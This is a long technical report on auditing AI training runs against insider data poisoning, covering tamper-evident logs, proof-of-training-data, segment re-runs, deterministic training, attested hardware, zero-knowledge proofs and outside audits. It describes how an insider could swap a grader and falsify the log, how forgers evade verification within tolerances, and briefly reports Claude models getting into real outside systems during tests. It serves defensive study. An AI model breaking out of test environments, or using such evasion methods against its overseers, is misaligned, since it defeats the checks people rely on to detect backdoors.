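Before the machine starts a program or changes permissions, the software makes it wait until the device has received every record so far. These events are rare, and attackers usually need one of them to take control. For frequent events, such as reading a file, the machine continues without waiting and sends the records within 15 milliseconds.

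The prototype cost $120 in parts. Across eight common programs, it slowed the machine by 6.3% on average, compared with 9.5% for Linux's standard audit system, which doesn't protect its records from an intruder. The slowdown varied widely, and the database program Redis ran 48% slower. Write-once drives, which Banerjee and Aarne recommend, would be slower than HardLog's device. A commercial write-once USB drive took 128 milliseconds to store a megabyte, while HardLog's device took 5.9 milliseconds.

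Ahmad and two colleagues argued that 15 milliseconds was short enough, because the real attacks they examined took hundreds. A year later, all three worked with Gandhi, Banerjee and others on *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (2023), which describes an attack that needed only about 5 milliseconds to load and run code that could overwrite records in memory. Before each event goes ahead, their system, OmniLog, moves the event's record to memory that the operating system can't reach. It then copies the record to disk. OmniLog slowed real programs by 3.2% to 3.6% on average.

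Gandhi and colleagues also compared 164 published attacks with the rules that audit systems use to decide what to record. Even the best set of rules captured only 15.4% of an average attack's steps. Faster storage wouldn't have saved the other steps, because the systems never recorded them.

Waiting for storage is much less of a problem for a training run than for a busy database. Even a 6-millisecond delay at each of 20,000 steps would add only two minutes, so the recorder could wait for confirmation at every step, not just when somebody introduces a new grader.

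HardLog would protect against an engineer who breaks into the training machine, but not against the administrator who holds the deletion key. It also assumes that the machine was trustworthy before the attack and that nobody physically tampers with the device, so it offers little protection against a dishonest developer. A company that wanted a HardLog device would have to build it, starting from Ahmad and colleagues' published code, which has been read-only since August 2025.

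### What US brokers have to keep

Securities brokers are a useful precedent because regulators have long required them to keep records that the firms might want to change. Under SEC Rule 17a-4, brokers that kept electronic records had to use write-once storage. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) summarises an alternative that the SEC added in October 2022. A firm may now use a system that allows changes if it keeps an audit trail of every edit and deletion, with the time and the person responsible, and can re-create the original record.

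Brokers had complained that they maintained write-once systems only to satisfy the rule. The copies were hard to search, and even the SEC's staff usually asked for records from the firms' everyday systems. They asked for the write-once copy only when they suspected that someone had altered a record.

Some firms wanted the rule to require only "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because it wanted to be able to test whether a firm could produce the original record. The rule no longer requires firms to prevent changes, but detecting them isn't enough. A broker with a perfect Merkle-tree log but no copy of the deleted record would fail under both options.

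The audit-trail option is less suitable for a training record. An investigation into poisoning starts from the suspicion that somebody changed something, which is the one situation in which SEC staff wanted the write-once copy. The firm runs the audit trail itself, so a dishonest firm may be able to falsify it. The 2022 changes also loosened another outside check by letting one of the firm's own executives promise to help regulators obtain its records. Previously, a third party with access to the records had to make that promise.

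A developer could reasonably use an audit trail for everyday working files and write-once storage for everything that a log entry refers to.

### When the law requires deletion

Training data can contain material that a developer isn't allowed to keep. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, and possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in many countries. If such a file is locked in compliance mode for ten years, the developer can't delete it during that time without closing the account.

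The developer should prepare for legally required deletions before training starts. The log itself should contain only salted commitments, so that nobody has to remove an entry. Each document in the archive should have its own encryption key, stored separately under two-person control. Destroying a key then makes only that document unreadable. Because Google's key service won't destroy a key that protects a locked file, a developer using Google would have to encrypt the documents itself before uploading them. Lawyers need to confirm in advance whether destroying a key counts as deletion, since the answer may depend on the country and the material. Where it doesn't count, the developer needs storage that allows deletion with outside approval.

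Separate commitments for each document also matter. If the log has one hash for a file of 100,000 documents, nobody can check the other 99,999 against that hash once one is erased. In a Merkle tree with each document as a leaf, the erased document's leaf hash stays in place and the proofs for all the others still work.

How much anyone can prove about the erased document depends on what the developer keeps:

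| What the developer erases | What the log can still prove |
|---|---|
| The document and every key to it, but not the salt | The run's record included a document at that position, and any copy that turns up later can be checked against it |
| The document, its keys and the salt | The run's record included a document at that position, but nobody can tell whether a later copy matches |

Keeping the salt is better for investigators, but it lets someone test guesses about the document's contents, so for personal data the developer may have to erase the salt too. Either way, an auditor can no longer exactly repeat the training steps that used the document.

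An insider could abuse this procedure by claiming that the poisoned environment contained personal data. Before destroying a key, the developer should, where the law allows, have someone outside the training team examine the material and sign a description of what it contained. The developer should then log that description, the legal reason for the deletion and the names of the two people who approved it. If the environment later turns out to have been poisoned, investigators will at least have an independent account of its contents and know who approved its deletion.

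## Checking that the recorded run produced the model

A witnessed log on write-once storage preserves false entries as well as true ones. The insider in the example run could also take over the recorder at step 12,000 and have it keep logging the original grader's hash while the replacement grader does the scoring. Every later proof would still succeed, and the archived grader would match the logged hash.

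Anyone with the training transcript (the data in order, code, settings and weight snapshots) can check whether it produces the model it is supposed to describe by repeating part of the run. They can start from the snapshot at step 12,000, repeat the next few hundred steps with the recorded inputs, and compare the result with the next snapshot. If the original grader's scores lead to different weights, the record is false.

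Passing this test shows only that the record is true. If the insider logged a poisoned file under an ordinary name, the repeated run will use the same file and reproduce the same poisoned weights. The record also has to cover earlier training. The example run started from a pretrained model, and a backdoor planted during pretraining would pass every check of the later run.

### Proof-of-learning

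Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021 to settle disputes over who owns a model. The owner saves snapshots of the weights during training and records which data was used between them. A verifier then repeats the training between some of the snapshots. A thief who had copied only the finished weights would not have this history, and faking one was supposed to take at least as much work as training the model.

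It turned out to cost less. *SciCheck* cites two later papers whose forged logs passed the check more cheaply than honest training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe two kinds of attack:

- **Choosing the starting point.** Training normally begins from random weights. A forger can pick "random" weights that already lie close to the finished model, and statistical tests of randomness are too loose to notice.
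- **Choosing the data.** A forger who knows the current weights can design or reorder training examples so that each step moves the model towards the weights they want to reach.

Proof-of-learning also relies on the forger wanting to save computation. A dishonest developer has already trained the model and may be willing to use more computation to hide what went into the training.

### Proof-of-training-data

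Choi and colleagues define a stricter goal, proof-of-training-data. A developer claims that the weights *W*\* came from training on the dataset *D*. A valid protocol must accept an honest transcript with high probability, despite small numerical differences between machines. It must also reject, with high probability, any transcript that names a different dataset, even if the forger used as much computation as is feasible. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are heuristics and don't provably meet this definition.

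A transcript has to meet two conditions. First, the developer must be unable to find a second dataset that would have produced the same weights through honest training. Second, the snapshots must have come from training on the declared data.

For the first condition, the developer has to derive the random seed from the data:

*s* = H(H(*d*₁) ‖ H(*d*₂) ‖ … ‖ H(*dₐ*) ‖ *r*)

Here *d*₁ to *dₐ* are the training examples and *r* is a 32-bit number that the developer chooses, which lets it run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples, so changing one letter of one example reshuffles the whole dataset. Nobody knows where an example will fall in training until the dataset is final, so a forger can't tailor one to a particular moment. A beacon value could again replace *r*, which would keep the developer from choosing the number.

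For the second condition, the verifier can re-run a segment. Let *Wᵢ₋₁* and *Wᵢ* be the recorded snapshots at its start and end, and let *Ŵᵢ* be the result of the re-run. The error is:

*e* = ‖*Ŵᵢ* − *Wᵢ*‖ ÷ ½(‖*Ŵᵢ* − *Wᵢ₋₁*‖ + ‖*Wᵢ* − *Wᵢ₋₁*‖)

The double bars mean the distance between two sets of weights. The formula divides the distance between the two runs' final weights by the average distance the runs moved the weights. If both runs moved the weights by 10 units and finished 0.2 units apart, the error is 0.02. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a tolerance, which has to be loose enough for almost all honest re-runs to pass.

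### The memorisation test

Re-running segments is expensive, so Choi and colleagues added a cheaper test based on how language models learn. Just after a model trains on a passage, it predicts that passage unusually well, and the advantage then fades. They measure this for an example *d* and a snapshot *W*:

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on *d*

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, so a high *M* means the model has memorized *d*. If the transcript is accurate, *M* should jump at the first snapshot after the model was trained on *d*. A fabricated snapshot won't show this jump.

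The same measurements can reveal data that the developer skipped but claims to have used, because skipped examples behave like held-out ones. Suppose the verifier sets a threshold so that 10% of held-out examples have smaller jumps. If the developer skipped half of a segment's data, at least 5% of that segment's examples should also fall below the threshold. Dividing the share of the segment's examples below the threshold by the same share for held-out examples gives an upper limit on the fraction the developer skipped.

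The verifier can run the tests on every segment if it samples 1% of the examples. This requires four sets of loss calculations: two on the segment's own examples, one on held-out examples, and one on random training examples. Calculating the loss on an example takes about a third of the computation needed to train on it, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3% of the original training computation. Any re-running takes additional computation.

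Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, for 18,000 steps and saved a snapshot every 1,000. They also examined public snapshots of three Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, whose makers had published the exact data order. Memorisation peaked at the matching snapshot in both families. The effect was clearer in larger models but appeared weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

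They then tried four ways of faking a GPT-2 transcript:

| What the forger does | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Joins the start of one run to the end of another | A large jump in the weights, and no memory of data from before the join |
| Hides that jump behind invented snapshots | The invented snapshots show no memory of the data that supposedly produced them |
| Claims data that the model never saw | The memorisation test flags the segment, and re-running it confirms the problem |
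| Trains on extra data without declaring it | Re-running the segment, which an unusually large change in the weights may point to |

Adding undeclared data is the closest match to hiding poisoned examples in the training set. The memorisation test can't detect the extra data because the verifier has no copy of it to test. Re-running training on one segment did expose it when Choi and colleagues increased that segment's data by 50% with similar text, or by 5% with code from GitHub. The segment's weights also changed by a suspicious amount, but a forger could avoid that by leaving out as much declared data as they added.

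Even the 5% addition came to nearly 25 million tokens, about a hundred times as much text as a poisoning attack with 250 documents of 1,000 tokens each. Choi and colleagues say that an efficient verifier is nearly certain to miss a difference of only a few examples, and that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors. The method could also miss a small direct edit to the weights.

### The odds of a random check

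Random re-runs can fail simply because they land in the wrong place. If *f* of a run's *N* segments are false and the verifier re-runs *k* at random, the chance of hitting at least one false segment is:

1 − C(*N* − *f*, *k*) ÷ C(*N*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The example run would have 1,000 segments if the developer saved a snapshot every 20 steps. Re-running 50 of them repeats 5% of the training and gives these odds:

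| False segments | Chance of hitting at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 93% |
| 100 | 99.6% |

An insider who left the replacement grader running to the end would have falsified 400 segments, and a verifier who re-ran ten segments at random would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. But if the insider used the replacement for only 20 steps, all the false entries could fall in one segment, and the verifier would have to re-run 950 of the 1,000 segments to have a 95% chance of including it.

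Shorter segments don't make such a brief change easier to catch, because re-running 5% of training still has only a 5% chance of covering it. They do help when the tampering is spread out, because the same amount of computation can check more randomly chosen segments. They also require saving the weights more often, which takes much more storage. *OVIG* modelled a fine-tuning job of a million steps that changed only 25 million parameters. Saving those parameters after every step would have taken 90.6 tebibytes in total, compared with 46.5 gibibytes if they were saved every 2,000 steps.

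SciCheck's experimental results were close to this arithmetic. SciCheck used small networks with up to 500,000 parameters and re-ran ten 50-step segments from each run. When a forger had made up 10% of a run, the formula predicts a pass rate of at most 35%, and the actual rate was between 31% and 49%, depending on the group. In the group with the highest rate, 22 of 45 runs passed, and in 21 of those the draws had missed the false segments. A single tampered segment would have had a 1.5% to 12% chance of being drawn. The forger also submitted statistics about each training step. When these were copied from genuine training, no statistical detector that SciCheck tried could distinguish them from honest ones.

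SciCheck also identifies two mistakes that would make the odds meaningless:

- **Revealing the draws too early.** If the verifier announces them during training, the developer knows it is safe to cheat after the last one. The draw should come from a beacon value released after witnesses have countersigned the run's final checkpoint.
- **Checking segments that don't connect.** A developer could present honest segments from one run and release the model from another. The hash at the end of each segment has to match the start of the next, and the last has to match the released model.

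Liu and Sharma sample 1% of updates during training, and their software replays them. It also hashes a projection at every step, which is meant to stop anyone from altering the weights between updates. The software detected poisoning-sized changes to the data almost every time, but the researchers had spread those changes evenly across the run. At a 1% sampling rate, the chance of replaying at least one false update is 63% if there are 100 of them and 1% if there is one. Their practical version also depends on an obfuscated program on the trainer's own machine, and they assume that the trainer can't forge the program's behaviour.

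### Re-running a suspected segment

The odds improve enormously once investigators know where to look. Suppose the company has found the hidden behaviour and knows its trigger. Investigators can then:

1. Test the middle snapshot for the behaviour, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. With 1,000 segments, about ten tests will find the first snapshot that has it, as long as the behaviour persists once the model has learned it.
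2. Re-run the segment just before that snapshot with the recorded data, settings and grader.
3. Compare the new weights with the recorded ones, and test the new model for the behaviour.

Re-running one chosen segment repeats 0.1% of the training. If that segment is the false one, investigators will have checked it, whereas re-running 50 random segments would take 50 times as much compute and miss it 95% of the time.

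The second half of step 3 can provide stronger evidence than any measure of distance. If the recorded snapshot has the behaviour and the re-run model doesn't, small rounding differences are an unlikely explanation. Investigators can repeat the segment several times to check this. If they have found a suspicious grader on somebody's disk, they can also run the segment with it. A close match to the recorded weights would then be good evidence that the original run used that grader.

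A behaviour may build up gradually, so the first snapshot that visibly shows it may come well after the tampering began. Investigators should also re-run several earlier segments. If they don't know the trigger, they have to rely on other clues, such as an unexplained restart, an unusually large change in the weights, or the hours when a suspect was using the system.

The developer must also have kept the snapshots. SciCheck lets the trainer delete every segment that the verifier didn't draw, which reduces storage by a factor of 5 to 17. That suits a check made soon after training, but an investigator who becomes suspicious six months later may find that the segment they need has been deleted. Each snapshot must also include the optimiser's internal state (running averages that affect the next update), because the run can't be continued from the weights alone.

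### Why honest re-runs differ

Even without tampering, two runs of the same training job usually end with slightly different weights, because computers round numbers and the rounded total depends on the order of addition. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU splits a long sum into thousands of parts, and different hardware groups the parts differently.

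*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists other causes. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. Some treat extremely small numbers as zero. The same random seed can also produce different numbers on different hardware.

These differences grow because each step starts from the result of the last. In short tests for *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), two runs with the same starting model and seed had matching losses for two steps and different ones from the third. The logged hash of the weights still proves which snapshot belongs to the run, but an honest re-run will produce a different hash, so the verifier needs the snapshot itself and a tolerance for differences.

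### Cheating within the tolerance

Any tolerance gives an attacker some room to tamper. *OVIG* tested how much by adding a small push towards a wrong answer to the normal training updates, as strong as each verification method allowed. The 100 targets were cases where the model only narrowly preferred the right answer, so flipping them was easier than planting a complete backdoor.

The attack flipped 86% of the targets in Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, both with no verification and when it had to pass the researchers' version of the memorisation test. When the verifier re-ran training segments and measured the distance between weights, the attack flipped none of the targets if the verifier compared weights after every step, 31% with 400-step segments, and all of them with 2,000-step segments. A single distance combines millions of parameters, so rounding differences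 can hide a change to a few of them.

*OVIG* instead calculates gradients from the recorded weights and from the re-run weights, and compares the whole spread of differences with the spread that honest re-runs produced on ten types of GPU. None of the attacks succeeded against it, even with 2,000-step segments. With five verifiers each re-running 5% of the job, it added 14.3% to the cost of training. However, its acceptance limits are specific to particular models and settings, and it doesn't cover attacks on the optimiser's internal state. It also checks only the segments that somebody re-runs, so it doesn't change the odds that a given segment is checked.

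### What exact repetition costs

If training could be re-run with bit-for-bit identical results, the verifier wouldn't need a tolerance. It could hash its own result and compare that with the hash in the log, which would reveal even a single altered bit.

The less demanding version makes a run repeatable on the same kind of machine with the same software. *DASH* (2026) reports that companies increasingly do this as standard practice, mainly to diagnose faults. Turning on the deterministic mode of a widely used attention program can lower throughput by up to 37.9%. *DASH* recovers some of that by rearranging the work, which makes the slowest part up to 1.28 times as fast. This is probably repeatable enough for a developer investigating a lone insider, because the company still has the machines it trained on, but outside auditors may not have the same hardware.

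Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn trained OPEN-1B, a model whose training anyone can check on different hardware. Their software adds numbers in the same order and generates the same random numbers on every device, and it keeps the data in the same order however many GPUs share the work. They trained the 1.6-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens using 48 GPUs. Gensyn published the data, a snapshot of the model every 100 steps and a hash for every step. An ordinary computer can replay a step of the 48-GPU run and get exactly the same result. No single machine could repeat the whole run, so the company hopes that many volunteers will each check a few steps.

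Without hashing, training this way was about five times slower than with ordinary optimised software. Hashing added about six seconds to steps that otherwise took roughly 22, bringing the slowdown to about 6.7 times. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of this added time by hashing on the GPU. Because of the overhead and limited resources, OPEN-1B trained on about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, and it did worse on benchmarks. The library that makes the arithmetic repeatable is also proprietary.

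Another approach lets the trainer use ordinary hardware but records how it rounded its calculations, so that a verifier can round the same way. According to *OVIG*, this adds 4.75 times as much computation as *OVIG*'s own method does, and about 1,149 times as much storage and data transfer.

Few developers are likely to accept a fivefold slowdown for a whole frontier run when they could investigate most suspicions by re-running one segment and allowing small numerical differences. Exact repetition makes more sense for short, sensitive stages of training.

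### Reinforcement learning

Proof-of-training-data doesn't cover reinforcement learning because its seed depends on hashes of all the training data, and the model produces much of that data during the run. Memorisation is also weaker evidence of what the model trained on. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) points out that tasks the model can already do well often cause only small updates, so they leave little trace in the weights.

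If the developer logs each step's rollouts and scores, a verifier can split the problem into three checks:

1. **Grade the recorded rollouts again.** Run the logged grader on them and compare the scores. In the example run, this would expose an insider who changed only the grader's hash, because the recorded scores came from the replacement. The check doesn't involve any training.
2. **Repeat the weight update.** A more careful insider might score every rollout with both graders, log the original's scores and train on the replacement's. The first check would pass, but updating the model with the logged scores would produce different weights.
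3. **Generate the rollouts again.** An insider might also log invented rollouts designed to push the weights in the desired direction. A verifier could catch this by checking whether the model at that step really produces them.

The first check takes little enough compute to run on every step if the grader is an ordinary program, so the verifier doesn't need to sample steps at random. But if the grader counts a timeout as a failure, an honest rollout may get a different score on a slower machine. If the grader is itself a language model, the verifier needs its exact weights and has to allow for rounding differences.

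The third check is the hardest, because a rounding difference can change one word of a rollout and therefore everything after it. Software that serves language models groups requests into varying batches, which affects the rounding. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), one set of tools produced identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, but cut throughput by about 61.5%. A later version reduced the loss to about 34%, and its developers extended it to fully reproducible reinforcement learning. Another project makes only selected requests repeatable, so the slowdown depends on how many need it.

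Usually one program generates text and another trains the model on it, and the two may calculate different probabilities for the same word. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) identifies one cause, the number of GPUs that share each calculation, and offers a method that makes the two programs agree exactly.

A developer that doesn't want to pay for exact generation could run the recorded text through the right model snapshot and check how likely the model was to write each word. Invented rollouts would often look improbable. This check wouldn't catch an insider who generated thousands of genuine rollouts and kept only those that pushed the model in the desired direction, unless a beacon value fixed the seed for each attempt.

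A run that used outside tools sometimes can't be repeated exactly. If the model searched the web in March, the same search in September may return different pages. The recorder therefore has to save each reply so that the verifier can feed it back to the model during the re-run. The re-run then depends on the saved replies being genuine. Few outside services sign their replies, so the developer would usually need the separate recorder to collect them.

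### Hardware that reports what it ran

Attested hardware is meant to show what happened during the run, whereas re-running checks the calculation afterwards. A protected part of the chip measures the software it loads and signs a statement about that software with a key the machine's owner can't extract. If the grader runs inside the protected area, replacing it changes the measurement, even if the insider controls the ordinary recorder.

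Atlas's small tests suggest that this adds little to training time. But users have to trust the chip's maker and the design of the protected area, as Xia, Xu and Wang point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). *OVIG* cites recent research showing that AI workloads in such hardware can still be vulnerable to attacks through the chip's internals or the host machine. Attestation is therefore more useful against an engineer with a password than against a dishonest developer, because the developer owns the machines and can open them up.

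Yonadav Shavit, who later helped design proof-of-training-data, proposed a different use of hardware in 2023. Firmware on each AI chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory. Inspectors could later collect fingerprints from a sample of chips and ask the developer for a training transcript that accounts for each one. Any fingerprint that no transcript accounted for would reveal a run the developer hadn't declared, which a log of declared runs can't do. The fingerprints wouldn't identify the grader, so inspectors would still have to re-run segments of the training. They would also have to trust the firmware and know where the chips were.

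Such fingerprints might add very little training time. Hashing OPEN-1B's state took six seconds per step, even with an inefficient method, so hashing it only once every 100 steps would have added an average of 0.06 seconds per step. Each chip in a large cluster holds only part of the model, though, so inspectors would need to know how the developer had divided it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

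A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer prove that it did a calculation correctly on committed data, without revealing the data. The developer writes each training step as a long list of equations, commits to every value in them, and produces a short proof that all the equations hold. A verifier can check the proof quickly, without repeating the training or trusting a chip maker.

Producing the proof is slow. GPUs are fast at the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses, but these proofs need exact arithmetic on much larger numbers and must cover every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. For a model with 7 billion parameters, proving a step uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, which fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU only because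 the software handles one layer at a time. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster proving, at 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step on two to four GPUs.

Those systems prove only adapter fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. If the same thousandfold ratio applied to the example run, proving all 20,000 two-minute steps on the same cluster would take about 76 years. Proving one disputed step would take about 33 hours. A company that refused to show anyone its data might accept that delay in a serious case.

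*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that needs much less computation but covers only the finished model's performance. The developer commits to the model's weights, an auditor then chooses test passages, and the developer proves how well the model does on them. Proving the main operations takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof leaves out the training steps, so it doesn't show how the model got its weights. A backdoored model would probably pass, as it would an ordinary benchmark.

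| Method | Added cost | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Random re-runs with a tolerance | 14.3% of training in *OVIG*'s test | Hitting the right segment, and a change too large for the tolerance |
| Re-running one suspected segment | 0.1% of training for one of 1,000 segments | A reason to suspect it, and saved snapshots |
| Exact repetition on any hardware | About five times the training time, before hashing | Software that does arithmetic identically everywhere |
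| Attested hardware | Less than 8% in Atlas's small tests | The chip maker, and nobody tampering with the machine |
| Fingerprints logged by chips | Probably small, but untested on a large run | The firmware, a count of the chips, and some re-runs |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | About 1,000 times the training time | Cryptography, and a correct description of the training step |

For the example run, the developer should regrade every recorded rollout as training proceeds, on a machine the training team can't change. It should also keep every snapshot, including the optimiser's state, for as long as it keeps the log. Regrading would have caught the simplest version of the false record within minutes of step 12,000. If the insider instead logged the original grader's scores but trained on the replacement's, investigators could use the saved snapshots to repeat the update in September and find the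 mismatch.

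## Opening the log to outside auditors and what it costs

A developer can itself regrade rollouts and repeat training steps, which is enough to catch a lone insider. If the developer is dishonest, outside auditors have to do these checks, because its own staff would be checking their leadership's account. How much the auditors can find out depends on what the developer lets them see.

### Four levels of access

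| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can conclude | Lone insider | Dishonest developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints only | Whether a log opened later matches the one that existed during the run | Exposes a later rewrite | Holds the company to whatever it logged at the time |
| Proofs for chosen entries | A particular file, grader or approval was in the record by a certain date | Shows when the grader changed | Catches a company that changes its answer, but not one that logged a false entry |
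| Contents, read on the developer's premises | What the recorded data, code and graders contain | Usually enough to find the swap | Catches contradictions, but not a careful forgery |
| Re-running in a facility both sides trust | The recorded inputs produce the recorded weights, in the segments tested | Exposes a false record even if the insider controlled the recorder | Tests the company's story against the model itself |

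An auditor who has only the example run's 40 checkpoints learns almost nothing about the training except when the log grew. The checkpoints become useful if the company opens the log in September, because the auditor can then check every entry against roots saved in March. This level of access takes hardly any work to provide, but the company can't add it after the run.

When the company proves only selected entries, the chance of catching a swap depends on who selects them. Suppose the company agrees to open ten of the 20,000 entries. If it makes the selection, it can take all ten from before the swap. If the auditor waits for the final checkpoint and then picks ten at random, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one lists the replacement grader, because 7,858 entries do. If the insider used the replacement for only 20 steps, the chance falls to 1%.

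The auditor can do better by asking for all 20,000 entries with their commitments still sealed. The grader's commitment stays the same until the version changes, so the auditor can see exactly where the change happened from those 20 megabytes of entries. The company then has to open only the commitments on either side of that change.

An outside researcher who finds a poisoned document can also ask whether the company trained on it. The company can prove that the document is in the record by revealing the document's salt and a few hashes, but it has no equally short proof that a document is absent. Because each file has its own salt, the researcher can't check the commitments for the document alone, and has to trust the company's denial or get someone to search the whole dataset.

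That search usually has to happen on the developer's premises. The closest precedent is from October 2026, when Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, workspace in its offices, company equipment and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). An auditor with similar access to the example run could read the replacement grader, see what it rewards, and ask who approved it.

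A dishonest company could rig its own laptop to report that a doctored file matches the logged hash. The auditor should therefore compute the hashes on a separate machine, which can stay in the building afterwards so that no files leave with it.

No team of people could read all 82 million rollouts in the example run, which would take one person about 680 working years at one minute each. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs that its models had reached the internet during tests, then had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. An auditor looking for poison should use a different company's model for this, since the developer's own model may be poisoned.

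Anthropic started that search because an earlier one had missed some transcripts. It noticed them in August while assembling material to share with METR, before the reviewers began reading. The transcripts contained a fourth case of a Claude model getting into a real outside system.

Re-running is the hardest level to arrange. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses repeating part of a declared job in a data centre that every party trusts not to leak it, and calls such shared infrastructure "a tall order". The report covers agreements between countries, but notes that many of the methods would also work for domestic rules.

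One alternative is to leave the work in the developer's data centre and make the building easier to check. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes linking hardware attestations with tamper-evident cameras and logged access controls. Outside auditors could then get proof of how the data centre is set up and what it is running.

In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed these problems at the Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD) workshop. The organisers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), warns that trusted hardware is probably not enough on its own if a nation-state controls the data centre. Some participants are therefore working on sensors that measure a chip's power use from outside. These readings are too coarse to reveal much about a developer's methods. They might expose an undeclared training run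 but would be very unlikely to show a change of grader.

### What METR saw and what the public saw

METR's reviews of Anthropic in October and November 2026 are the best available guide to what outside review of a frontier developer depends on, although METR was not looking for poisoned training data.

For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report on the risks of its models. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models' abilities were limited. But after seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

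The three reviewers could see more than the public, but only what Anthropic had chosen to write down. METR had much more direct access to the evidence for the next assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at the company, with a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

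According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying its release could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

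A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on the private version of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

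A tamper-evident log would not have closed that gap, because nobody had altered a record. The company had chosen what to publish. The same could happen with a training audit if a developer let auditors read everything and then redacted the part about the grader.

Lawmakers have faced this problem too. A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter on December 4 but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) backs a proposal that the US Congress subpoena the company.

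A commitment could solve one small part of this problem. If METR had published a salted hash of the unredacted report in November, a committee that eventually received a copy could check that it was the same document. The committee would still have to get the copy and judge the evidence in it.

An audit agreement can also limit what redactions hide. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. Such a statement makes a report much more useful to readers. The agreement for a training log should always let the auditor publish which checks passed, which failed, and how many commitments the developer declined to open, since none of this reveals a training method.

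### A cost estimate for one run

Suppose the example run trains a model with a trillion parameters and costs $100 million. The speeds below come mostly from work described in earlier sections. The salaries and service fees are assumptions, so the totals are rough.

A snapshot from which training can resume takes up about 14 bytes per parameter. The weight itself takes 2, a more precise copy takes 4, and the optimiser's two running averages take 8. The whole snapshot is therefore:

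10¹² parameters × 14 bytes = 14 terabytes

If 1,000 machines each hash their own share at a gigabyte per second, the time needed is:

14,000 gigabytes ÷ 1,000 gigabytes per second = 14 seconds

A small Merkle tree then combines the 1,000 results. With a snapshot every 20 steps, the run produces 1,000 snapshots, which take 3.9 hours in total to hash. If training stopped for each hash, the run would take 0.6% longer and cost about $580,000 more. The machines could avoid most of that cost by hashing a copy in the background.

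Storing the snapshots can cost much more than hashing them. A thousand snapshots take up 14 petabytes. Amazon charges roughly $1 per terabyte per month for a slow archive and $21 for storage that responds at once. At those rates, five years of storage would cost $840,000 in the archive or $17.6 million in the faster storage.

Banerjee and Aarne write that a comprehensive audit trail requires a snapshot at every training step and expect this to create major storage bottlenecks. The example run supports this, as it would produce 280 petabytes of data that would cost almost $17 million to keep for five years, even in the slow archive.

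The log is small, and a private server for it might cost $500 a month. Public witnesses are free, but a developer that wanted dependable service might pay seven organisations $10,000 each to act as witnesses. Timestamping every step would add $200.

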